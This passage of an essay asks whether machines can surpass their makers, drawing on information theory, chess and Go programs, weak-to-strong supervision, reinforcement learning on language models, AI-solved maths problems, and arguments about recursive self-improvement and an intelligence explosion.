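| 15 | the model soon predicted well | low | low |
| 30 | the model made no progress | low | high |
| 54 | the model kept improving | high | medium |

The three programs are almost identical and take almost the same time to run. The algorithmic bound means that none of them can add more than a few bits to its starting row. But rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, though the rule itself contains no description of them. A model that cannot work through all 48 steps can predict better by learning how these patterns behave.

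Another experiment with rule 54 shows how much this depends on the observer. One kind of model had to predict the final row directly, while another could write out the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct kind did better, and its epiplexity rose as it presumably learned more about the patterns. Above a certain amount of computing power, the kind that could write out the rows suddenly did better, probably because it had learned to apply the rule step by step. The epiplexity then fell sharply, because the rule is much shorter than a catalogue of the patterns it produces.

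The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, with either the moves or the final position first. Working out the final position from the moves is straightforward, but guessing the moves from the final position is hard. The records with the position first were harder for the models to predict and had a higher epiplexity. Models trained on them later did much better at judging who was ahead in a position, although the games were the same.

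Epiplexity drops the assumption of unlimited computing time, both for training a model and for using it, and it separates structure from noise, which Shannon's entropy and K(x) count together. The theory is weaker than the experiments, though. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove only that epiplexity can grow very slowly, with the logarithm of the size of the data. They estimate it by training neural networks, and one of their two methods typically gives figures several times as large as the other. They also warn that a model can learn a lot of structure that is useless for a given task.

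A defender of the design reading could appeal to this dependence on the observer. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, points out that the epiplexity of a simulator's output may collapse for a learner who receives the simulator's code. The maker wrote the code, so perhaps the maker has nothing to learn from the output. But the code helps only an observer who has time to run it. The engineer with the wing knew every line of the simulation and still needed a computer to find out what followed from it.

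### Why Ashby needed both words

Ashby held that no system can select well except through information "received and processed". Usable information shows how the two are related. Let X be what a system receives, t(X) what it computes from X, and Y the thing it needs to know about. If the system already knows how common each value of Y is, then

I_V(t(X)→Y) ≤ I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

The first inequality holds because a limited observer cannot predict better than an unlimited one, and the second is the data-processing inequality. The system's input fixes the right-hand side, so computing can raise only the left-hand side, as it did from 0 to 1 bit in the example with the two switches.

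Someone who has received no information about a face-down card can't identify it by thinking harder. With the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, mathematicians had a precise statement and the axioms they needed, and no further observation of the world would have settled the question.

However, receiving a result can save the work of computing it. Someone who receives a finished proof only has to check it. Alpöge and Claude did not have to start from the axioms either. Torres reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that their argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Those theorems may add very little algorithmic information to the axioms, but having them saves the work of proving them again.

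Readers have to do a lot of work to understand even a complete proof. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. Anyone can download all 17 million lines of the proof, but doing so does not give them the understanding that a number theorist would gain from studying it for a year.

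## Can a model trained on human work become better than the people it learned from?

Language models such as Claude first learn by predicting text, most of it written by people. This makes them a good test of the dictum in its widest form, which counts a machine's teachers among its makers. A defender of the dictum can turn to this form when the designers can't be credited with everything the machine does, just as they could count the telephone company as a maker in Ashby's example. The test is whether a language model can do something that none of its millions of teachers could.

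A learner can surpass its teachers in at least three ways. It can cancel out their mistakes. It can have abilities that its teachers bring out but don't have themselves. Or it can try things for itself and learn from a verifier, which is anything that shows whether an attempt succeeded, such as the rules of a game or a proof checker.

### Three advisers and a chess model

Suppose three advisers answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. All three are right 21.6 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 43.2 per cent of the time, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 such advisers, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

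This is consistent with the data-processing inequality. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, one adviser supplies about 0.029 bits of information about the right answer, and three together supply about 0.084. The majority verdict supplies about 0.064, which is more than any one adviser but less than all three, because it doesn't record whether the vote was unanimous. Voting helps only if the advisers make different mistakes. If they all learned from the same bad book, a hundred of them may be no better than one.

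*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can take a vote of this kind without being designed to. The researchers trained small language models on records of chess games people had played on Lichess. Each model learned only to predict the next character of a record. It was not given the rules and had to play without a view of the board. If it failed to produce a legal move in five tries, it lost. The three models were trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively.

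How well the models played depended on their temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely move. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move about as often as the players it learned from did. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of this case, the model's results are an average of those players' results, so they can't be better than the best player's. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely move. Suppose that in some position 40 per cent of players find the right move, while the other 60 per cent divide evenly among six blunders. The model would blunder 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, but hardly ever at a temperature near zero.

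The models that learned from players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95 per cent. Much of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, presumably those where a blunder would have done serious damage.

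The third model did not get past a rating of 1500. Zhang and colleagues think the players it learned from were too alike, and they found less variety in the moves of the stronger groups. They suggest that random mistakes roughly account for the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not for the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. If stronger players share misconceptions, voting won't remove those misconceptions.

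A model can become better than a single expert it learned from if the expert's mistakes are random. Zhang and colleagues prove this for an expert who usually makes the best move but sometimes picks one at random. Taken together, the expert's games show how the expert would play without the random mistakes.

These results refute the performance reading of the dictum, even if the teachers count as makers. They are much weaker evidence against the knowledge reading, because the good moves came from the teachers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not. The results are also consistent with the view that information limits intelligence, because each model learned from far more games than any of its teachers could have played.

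### A weak teacher and a strong student

In 2023 a team at OpenAI wanted to know how people might supervise machines more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this by having a weak model supervise a strong one. They taught a small model a task, had it label new examples (some of them wrongly), and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which showed how well it could do with a perfect teacher. Their measure of success was the share of the gap that the student recovered:

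(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the model trained on correct labels 90, the student has recovered half the gap between the other two. A student that copied its teacher would recover none of it.

The students almost always did better than their teachers. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a much weaker model. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training that favoured the student's own answer when it disagreed with the label. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. Students recovered less on other tasks. On chess puzzles, the share ranged from almost nothing with the weakest teachers to more than 40 per cent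 when teacher and student were closer in size. Students usually recovered about 10 per cent when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

One explanation for the student outperforming its labels is that GPT-4 had already learned most of what it needed in its earlier training, so the labels only had to show it which task to do. The teacher is like Ashby, who only has to tell his secretary to call Green because the secretary already has the directory.

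Another explanation is that some mistakes are hard to copy. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose the true answers lie on a straight line and the teacher's estimates are scattered around it. The student can draw only straight lines, and draws the one that fits the estimates best. By Pythagoras's theorem, applied in as many dimensions as there are estimates,

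(teacher's error)² = (student's error)² + (disagreement)².

The student leaves out most of the scatter because no straight line can reproduce it. A student that could draw any curve would reproduce every estimate, mistakes included, and so would not improve on them. Similarly, when the student in the experiments was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to learn the teacher's mistakes.

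This is strong evidence against the performance reading if the weak model counts as a maker. It doesn't show that a machine can know more than people do, because GPT-4's abilities came from what people had written. Burns and colleagues warn that this may have made the abilities unusually easy to bring out. The student also stayed within the information limit, since it had learned from the text it was trained on earlier as well as from the labels.

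### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

A learner with a verifier may need no human examples. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go, a neural network with random weights, a search procedure and a way of learning from its own games.

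For each position, the network produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program used these to explore 1,600 continuations, so its choice was usually better than the move the network rated highest before the search. Training then adjusted the network to match the search results and the actual winner more closely. Samuel's checkers program had corrected its scoring in a similar way, but that scoring used features Samuel had chosen.

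AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days, then won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger version played 29 million games over forty days and won 89 out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had won sixty straight online games against top professionals. Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network on the games of human experts. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the network trained on its own games became the stronger player within a day.

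AlphaZero used nearly the same method for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. According to the team's 2018 paper in *Science*, it trained for nine hours on 44 million games of chess, then played a thousand games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest.

Schut and colleagues then asked whether people could learn from AlphaZero. Before showing its concepts to the four grandmasters, they discarded any that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero couldn't learn from examples. They also looked for concepts that AlphaZero's games expressed better than human games did. The grandmasters' improvement afterwards is therefore some evidence that the program had found things people could learn but hadn't yet.

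The performance, foresight and knowledge readings all fail here. Defenders can't rescue them by attributing the programs' skill to human players, because the programs had never seen a human game. The dispute over the design reading is unchanged.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, and a win or loss gives at most one bit, so the verifier gave it at most 4.9 million bits of results. But the rules, the program and its random numbers together determine every result, so the games made existing information about Go usable but, by Shannon's measure, added none. A wind tunnel does supply new information, but in both cases the machine stays within the information limit. AlphaGo Zero mainly shows how much a system can gain from processing when it receives almost no information.

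### Do language models learn anything new from a verifier?

Engineers now train language models in a similar way. They begin with a base model, which has learned to predict text. The model writes several answers to a maths problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Models do much better afterwards, but researchers disagree about whether they gain new abilities or just use their old ones more reliably.

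Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model gets right in at least one of k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model's chance of solving each in one attempt changes as follows.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
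| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt, but the base model does better with 256 attempts, because it almost always solves A and usually solves B, which the trained model can no longer solve.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and problems that include pictures. On the Minerva set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's successful answers to 25 of the hardest problems it solved in another set, they found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24. They concluded that the base model sets an upper bound on what this kind of training can achieve. A small model trained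 on a stronger model's written solutions did exceed that bound.

The lesser effect, which critics call "sharpening", is what Ashby meant by intelligence. If training raises the chance of a correct answer from one in a thousand to nine in ten, it adds log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits, of selection. Ashby's doodling child also became more selective and less productive. It is also not obvious what it means for an answer to be in the base model already. Random typing will solve any problem given enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are practical, which is true, but the bound then depends partly on how many attempts are allowed.

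*ProRL* (short for prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, disputed that conclusion. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps, on logic puzzles and science questions as well as maths and code, and took measures to keep its answers varied. It learned to solve some problems that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. The gains were largest where the base model was weakest. On some maths problems that the base model handled well, pass@k fell at high k, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

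Newer work suggests that training can add some abilities while removing others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that, during ordinary training, a model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve others. Its average could therefore fall even though it had gained something. When the updates came only from the hardest group of training problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This is good evidence against a strict upper bound, though not conclusive. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 77 per cent of the time, so the base model may already have had some of the "new" abilities but rarely shown them.

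The order of training also seems to matter. According to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), when a model had already been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. When reinforcement learning started from a model trained only to predict text, both pass@1 and pass@32 improved, perhaps because the model had to find the solutions itself.

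By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed which answers a model gave without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that ordinary training can erase a base model's ability to solve problems it gets right only occasionally, where extra attempts are most useful. That study tested one family of models on two sets of maths problems. Its method protects such abilities, but adding new ones requires something more, such as search, tools or a stronger model's solutions.

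The information limit explains part of this. When a verifier reports whether an attempt succeeded, the learner gains one bit if the chance of success was even, about 0.011 bits on average if it was one in a thousand, and nothing if success was impossible. A model that fails every attempt at a problem is like the searcher for the hidden string whose score stays at zero until all twenty digits are right. One remedy is to start with easier problems and work up to harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such a curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

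Sharpening alone refutes the performance reading, since a trained model can be more reliable than the people who wrote its problems. Whether this kind of training refutes the knowledge reading depends on the problems. If people wrote the answer key, somebody already knew the answers, though perhaps not the model's way of reaching them.

### What happens when models copy models?

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tried training without a verifier in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and so on. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

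When each generation of a model is trained only on the previous generation's output, rare things disappear first. If a word makes up one thousandth of a text and each generation learns from a sample of 1,000 words, the word has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the first sample. Once it is gone, no later generation can get it back. The data-processing inequality applies at every step, so no generation can have more information about the original articles than its predecessor had.

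Collapse is avoidable if the original data stay in use. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, keeping a tenth of the original text made the decline much milder. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, compared replacing the earlier data with each generation's output and adding the output to the earlier data. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, but if the data accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its first value. The researchers saw the same contrast when they trained language models and image generators.

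These results support the information limit, because nobody expects copying to add information about the original. They support the dictum only for machines that do nothing but copy. AlphaZero trained only on its own games and kept improving, because each game's result helped separate good moves from bad. Shumailov's models had no such check, so they resemble a line of Paley's watches in which each watch makes a slightly faulty copy of itself and nobody tests whether the copies keep time.

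### Open problems in mathematics

A stricter test of the knowledge reading uses problems that nobody has solved, so the human teachers don't have the answers even collectively.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. By August OpenAI had announced solutions to ten more major problems. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) called the solutions extraordinarily impressive, but noted that almost all of the most famous successes so far were counterexamples. He also doubted that models were yet better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics, because models that good and that fast should have produced far more results.

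In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the papers fully solve 63 per cent of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27 per cent. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing. Complete proofs in Lean exist for 42 per cent. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the other proofs and repaired fourteen. Only 78 of the 372 results (21 per cent) are counterexamples.

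*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Thirty-two were resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so the pattern Gowers noticed in August has not lasted.

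Counts like these need care. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on a well-known list of Erdős's questions changed from "open" to "solved", but Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier without anyone noticing. Such an oversight is less likely with the hundred most discussed problems in mathematics. Dividing the credit is a larger difficulty, since djbinder's wave of results includes work by people with heavy AI assistance. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps its own list of open problems, counts one as "solved by AI" only if the core ideas unambiguously came from the AI. It refused to count one solution because an author said it would be "practically impossible" to draw a sharp line between the human and machine reasoning. Ashby's two switches present the same difficulty, since neither contribution means much without the other.

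Even so, some of the October results came from a model working on a problem that people had only posed, and these refute the knowledge reading in its widest form. One can still argue that people supplied the ingredients. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. He found it in the model's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems he thought could hardly be further apart. The paper that proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a few weeks before the full proof, describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

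Sauer was stunned to see his trick in those solutions, so a defender of the design reading would have trouble arguing that he and his colleagues put the solutions in. If supplying the trick counted as putting in the solutions, he would also deserve credit for every theorem that any future mathematician proves with it, and nobody gives credit that way among people.

None of this exceeds the information limit, for the same reason that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not. Which of the three ways of surpassing a teacher mattered most is less clear. A model that has read most of mathematics can combine methods even when no single person knows them all, and training with a verifier probably helped it tell good combinations from bad ones. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the problems, with condensed summaries of the model's attempts, so outsiders can seldom trace how the model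 found a proof.

Mathematicians can study the proofs, as the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in all 372 solutions could use them to do new things. But reading all 722 papers at one a week would take nearly fourteen years.

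## Can a machine build a machine better than itself, again and again?

AlphaZero plays better chess than the people who built it, but it can't design a better AlphaZero. If a machine designed its own successor, the machine would be the maker, and the dictum would imply that the successor couldn't be better than the machine.

### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann noticed in the 1940s that ordinary experience with machines supports something like the dictum. A machine tool is usually more complicated than the parts it cuts. Quotewise's *John von Neumann* reproduces a passage in which he describes a strong impression that complication is "degenerative", because whatever builds a thing must be more complicated than the thing. A line of machines building machines would then get simpler with each generation. Living things, however, have offspring as complicated as themselves,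 and over millions of years some of their descendants have become much more complicated.

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann proposed that machines below a certain level of complication can build only simpler machines, while a machine above that level can build one as complicated as itself, or more so. In his posthumous book *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he explains that by complication he means how involved an object's operations are, not how many parts it has, and admits that the idea is vague.

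His design for a machine above the threshold has four parts:

- a constructor, which builds any machine that a tape describes;
- a copier, which duplicates any tape;
- a controller, which runs the other two in the right order;
- a tape that describes the constructor, the copier and the controller.

The constructor reads the tape and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the tape, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and starts it running. Von Neumann's design uses the tape in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, while the copier duplicates it mark by mark without interpreting it. The tape therefore does not need to contain a description of itself, and a description of that description, without end. Cells treat DNA in much the same way, although nobody knew this when von Neumann lectured on the theory at the University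 of Illinois in 1949.

If the tape also describes a lathe, which the parent machine lacks, the offspring will have everything its parent had plus a lathe. The parent will have built a machine more complicated than itself. By the algorithmic measure, though, the offspring contains nothing new, because its parent already carried the lathe's description. A defender of the design reading can still ask who wrote that description.

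Random errors can change the tape without anyone rewriting it. An error in the description of the constructor, copier or controller will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce. An error in the description of the lathe gives the offspring and all its descendants a different lathe, because the copier duplicates the altered tape. If a parent's own lathe gets bent, its offspring still have straight ones. According to WordDisk's *Von Neumann universal constructor*, separating the constructor from the copier makes it possible for a line of machines to accumulate changes to the tape.

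According to Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann's real goal was a machine that could build a better machine, again and again. He thought copying alone was trivial, since crystals do it, and wanted to know how complicated a machine must be before natural selection can improve its descendants. Paley's watch made exact copies, so it doesn't cover machines that improve over generations. But von Neumann's tape supplies only the variation, so something in the surroundings still has to favour the better lathes.

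A more recent paper, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, formally defines the threshold. It ranks each machine by its ability to generate others, and proves that this rank usually falls from parent to offspring, but need not if the parent's rank is high enough. So the dictum may fairly describe simple machines, the only kind anyone had built in Descartes' time.

### Good's intelligence explosion

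I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing, applied a similar idea to intelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good expected an "intelligence explosion", which would make the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Yampolskiy (2015) quotes both Good and Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, who predicted a "rapid evolutionary process" once programs could genuinely improve themselves.

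Good's argument is very short, and it helps to spell it out:

1. People build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines.
2. The best machine it can design is therefore better than the best that people can design, which is at least as good as the machine itself. So it can design a successor better than itself.
3. If a better machine is also a better designer, the same reasoning applies to the successor, and to every machine after that.

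On the performance reading, the dictum would rule out step 1 and every later step, so Good's argument requires it to be false for each new maker in the series. The machines described so far show that it is false for many tasks, but not that it is false for designing machines or that it stays false as the designers improve.

Even an endless series of improvements might produce only a limited gain. If the first improvement adds one unit of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total never reaches two units. The philosopher Thorstad describes the hypothesis as requiring growth to accelerate, which is a much stronger claim than that each machine can build a slightly better one.

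### How much can a closed program gain?

The simplest objection to Good is that a program with no outside help has nowhere to get anything new. Matt Mahoney, a programmer who works on data compression, set out the conditions for such a program on a mailing list, in *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008), where "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement. He ruled out programs that change at random while something outside them selects the best, and programs that receive outside information about how to improve. The program must work everything out for itself, which excludes evolution and Ashby's homeostat.

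Mahoney later proved that such a program gains algorithmic information extremely slowly. Let P₁ be the original program, which writes P₂, which writes P₃, and so on. To reproduce Pₙ, one needs only P₁ and the number n, because one can run P₁, run what it writes, and stop at the nth program. The shortest description of Pₙ therefore cannot be much longer than those two things:

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c.

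Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, plus a small number more to mark where the number ends. Each generation takes at least one computing step, so the gain grows no faster than roughly the logarithm of the running time. A program that rewrote itself a billion times a second for a billion years would gain about 85 bits, too few to store three ten-digit telephone numbers.

A machine can produce another with more algorithmic information than itself, as Peter de Blanc pointed out in an example that McCabe (2008) quotes from the same discussion. In the example, a machine copies itself exactly, except that it adds one to a model number in its memory. It has infinitely many descendants, all different. Only finitely many machines can have as little algorithmic information as the first one, so some of the descendants must have more. But the extra information is only a model number, which does not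 make the later machines better.

The example also shows what is wrong with using Mahoney's bound against Good. If extra algorithmic information can be worthless, perhaps a machine can improve greatly without gaining much of it. AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go, seems to be such a case. If its random numbers came from a short seed, anyone with the original program, the seed and the number of games could reproduce the trained network, just as P₁ and n are enough to reproduce Pₙ. Over 4.9 million games, the network went from random moves to superhuman play, but it would have gained only about 22 bits, which record just when the training stopped.

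The bound also leaves out improvements in speed. A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* points out that a new machine may run much faster than its maker's simulation of it. The commenter was replying to the argument that a machine can build only what it could already simulate, which would make building it pointless. A program can improve itself by finding a faster program that provably does the same job. A successor that gives the same answers in a second instead of a year is a major improvement, even if its algorithmic information is the same.

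One participant in another thread, *A model of RSI*, thought that a program that rewrites itself is only an illusion, because one can always treat the changing part as data and the rest as a fixed program. One can describe it that way, but AlphaGo Zero's weights are also data, and changing them turned a beginner into a champion.

Mahoney's bound rules out learning arbitrary facts about the world through self-improvement alone. A sealed program can't find out a plumber's telephone number by improving itself, however long it runs. But the bound applies only to sealed programs, and real systems read text, run experiments and talk to people.

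### Does self-training stall?

The next objection concerns language models in particular. In January 2026 the computer scientist Hector Zenil argued that they can't improve indefinitely by training on their own output. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, represents each round of training as a mixture:

P′ = αP + (1 − α)Q.

P is the distribution of real data, Q is the distribution of the current model's output, and α is the share of fresh real data in the training mixture. The next model learns to match that mixture, P′. If α stays above zero, and model capacity and sample size are unlimited, each round removes a fraction α of the remaining difference between Q and P. With α at one tenth, about a tenth of the original difference remains after 22 rounds.

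Zenil then lets α fall to zero, so that the models eventually learn only from one another. Each finite sample misses some rare cases, which leads to the loss of variety known as model collapse. The models' averages also drift, because each round adds a random error and there are no real data to correct the drift.

This conclusion assumes that the learner only imitates its data, that real data fade away, that each round adds an error of about the same size, and that nothing independent checks the output. The error need not stay the same size. In the simplest case, if each generation learns from a sample twice as large as the previous one, the average squared drift never exceeds twice what the first round contributed. A more serious problem is that Zenil treats the fading of real data as part of becoming autonomous, when a machine that no longer relies on human text can still collect real data,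 for example with a telescope.

In the January version, Zenil made an exception for AlphaZero, because the rules of a game give perfect feedback, but held that no perfect verifier exists for open-ended subjects. A revised version with a new title is much more cautious. It grants that exact self-imitation leaves a model unchanged, and that a highly autonomous system could keep seeking outside evidence. It also counts a model as open if it tests its code, submits proofs to a checker or measures something in the world.

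The revised paper includes an experiment that separates these cases. Zenil took 48 hidden rules from a collection of 11,250. Each rule generates a string of 0s and 1s. A program saw the first eight digits and then received one more digit in each of 14 rounds. The digit came from one of three sources.

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on 64 further digits | Rules found | Average rounds needed |
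|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 54% | 2% | 14.7 |
| The true string, at a random place | 99% | 88% | 7.3 |
| The true string, where the leading candidates disagreed most | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |

A failure counts as 15 rounds. When the program learned from its own predictions, it did little better than a coin toss. But the rule it chose always matched every digit it had accepted, so it had no internal sign that anything was wrong.

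The five rounds in the last row roughly match a count of bits. Picking one rule out of 11,250 takes about 13.5 bits. The first eight digits can supply up to 8 of these, which leaves about 5.5, and each further digit supplies at most one.

In a second experiment, Zenil kept the evidence fixed at 16 digits and let programs search through longer and longer candidate rules. A small neural network trained on those digits predicted later ones with 54 per cent accuracy. Averaging the predictions of all the rules that fitted the digits eventually reached 75 per cent. The collection of possible rules, which Zenil had supplied, helped greatly, but the gain from a wider search came from computing alone. So a system that receives nothing new can still improve until it has worked out everything it can infer from its evidence.

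### Chollet and Yudkowsky on outside resources

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, objected to Good's idea on broader grounds in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that a brain is only one part of a system with a body, an environment and a culture. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. People can work on AI today because they have books, computers and one another, so Chollet expected civilisation as a whole, not any individual, to create superhuman AI. He wrote that those AIs could develop AI greater than themselves "no more than any of us can."

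This is the dictum again, applied to individuals, and it exposes a gap in Good's argument. Good compared his machine with "any man", but no single person will have designed it. A machine could be a better designer than any individual and still be worse than the thousands of people, with their tools, who produced it. Step 2 would then fail. Similarly, Hume's carpenter could build a fine ship but could never have invented one alone.

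In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that a single agent sometimes overtakes a civilisation. AlphaGo Zero took three days to surpass the knowledge of Go that human players had built up over many generations. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. Yudkowsky suspects that people combine their efforts badly because speech is so slow. He asked what makes designing AI different from Go, where one agent can surpass everybody.

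Building better AIs may differ from learning Go in how hard it is to tell whether an attempt worked. A computer can play a game of Go to the end in moments and apply the rules to see who won. A new AI design may need weeks of training before anyone knows whether it is better, and "better" is harder to define than winning a game.

Yudkowsky agreed that every mind needs some experience of its environment, but denied that it must need a lot. He gave the example of predicting a coin with an unknown bias. After h heads and t tails, a rule due to Laplace puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

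(h + 1) / (h + t + 2).

The rule starts by giving heads a probability of one half. If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the prediction will be close to 73 per cent after a couple of hundred tosses. Someone who knew the bias from the start would have only a small and temporary advantage. This seems right, and the information limit does not support Chollet here, because it implies that a machine needs evidence but not that the evidence must arrive slowly.

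Chollet also argued that self-improving systems, such as science, run into bottlenecks and so progress at a roughly steady pace. Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially. He largely accepted Chollet's account of recent science, but blamed the way people organise it. One of Chollet's examples was that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920. The wave of AI results that djbinder counted has since made that example out of date.

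The remaining disagreement is mostly about which resource is scarce. Chollet wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined researchers who think a thousand times faster but can do no new experiments in physics or biology, and guessed that AI might progress fifty times as fast. He also guessed that giving ordinary researchers computers a thousand times as fast would speed up progress at most fivefold. If he is right, thinking matters far more than experiments. In 2017 there was little evidence either way.

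### Machines that choose experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. It uses eight problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model being tested planned each experiment and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run had up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

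They scored each model by how efficiently it used the chip. If the expert needs all 40 hours to reach a result and the model reaches it in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost, though the true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. The problems were chosen to give quick, easily checked results, and nobody asked the models to decide which problems were worth solving.

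The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of accelerating. The models' speed at matching experts is therefore improving much faster than their ability to surpass them. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month trend into an existing forecasting model, the estimated chance that improvements in choosing experiments could alone sustain an explosion rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this substitution naive, and it assumes that the trend will continue.

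One reason to expect self-improvement to slow down eventually is that intelligence can reduce the number of observations needed only so far. Good yes-or-no questions can find one card among 1,024 with ten answers instead of hundreds of guesses, but no amount of intelligence will reliably reduce the ten to five. In Zenil's experiment, choosing the questions well reduced the average from 7.3 rounds to 5.0, which left little more to gain. But real experiments can return much more than one bit, so researchers may be a very long way from the best possible choices. A researcher who knows more theory can also rule out more possibilities before starting.

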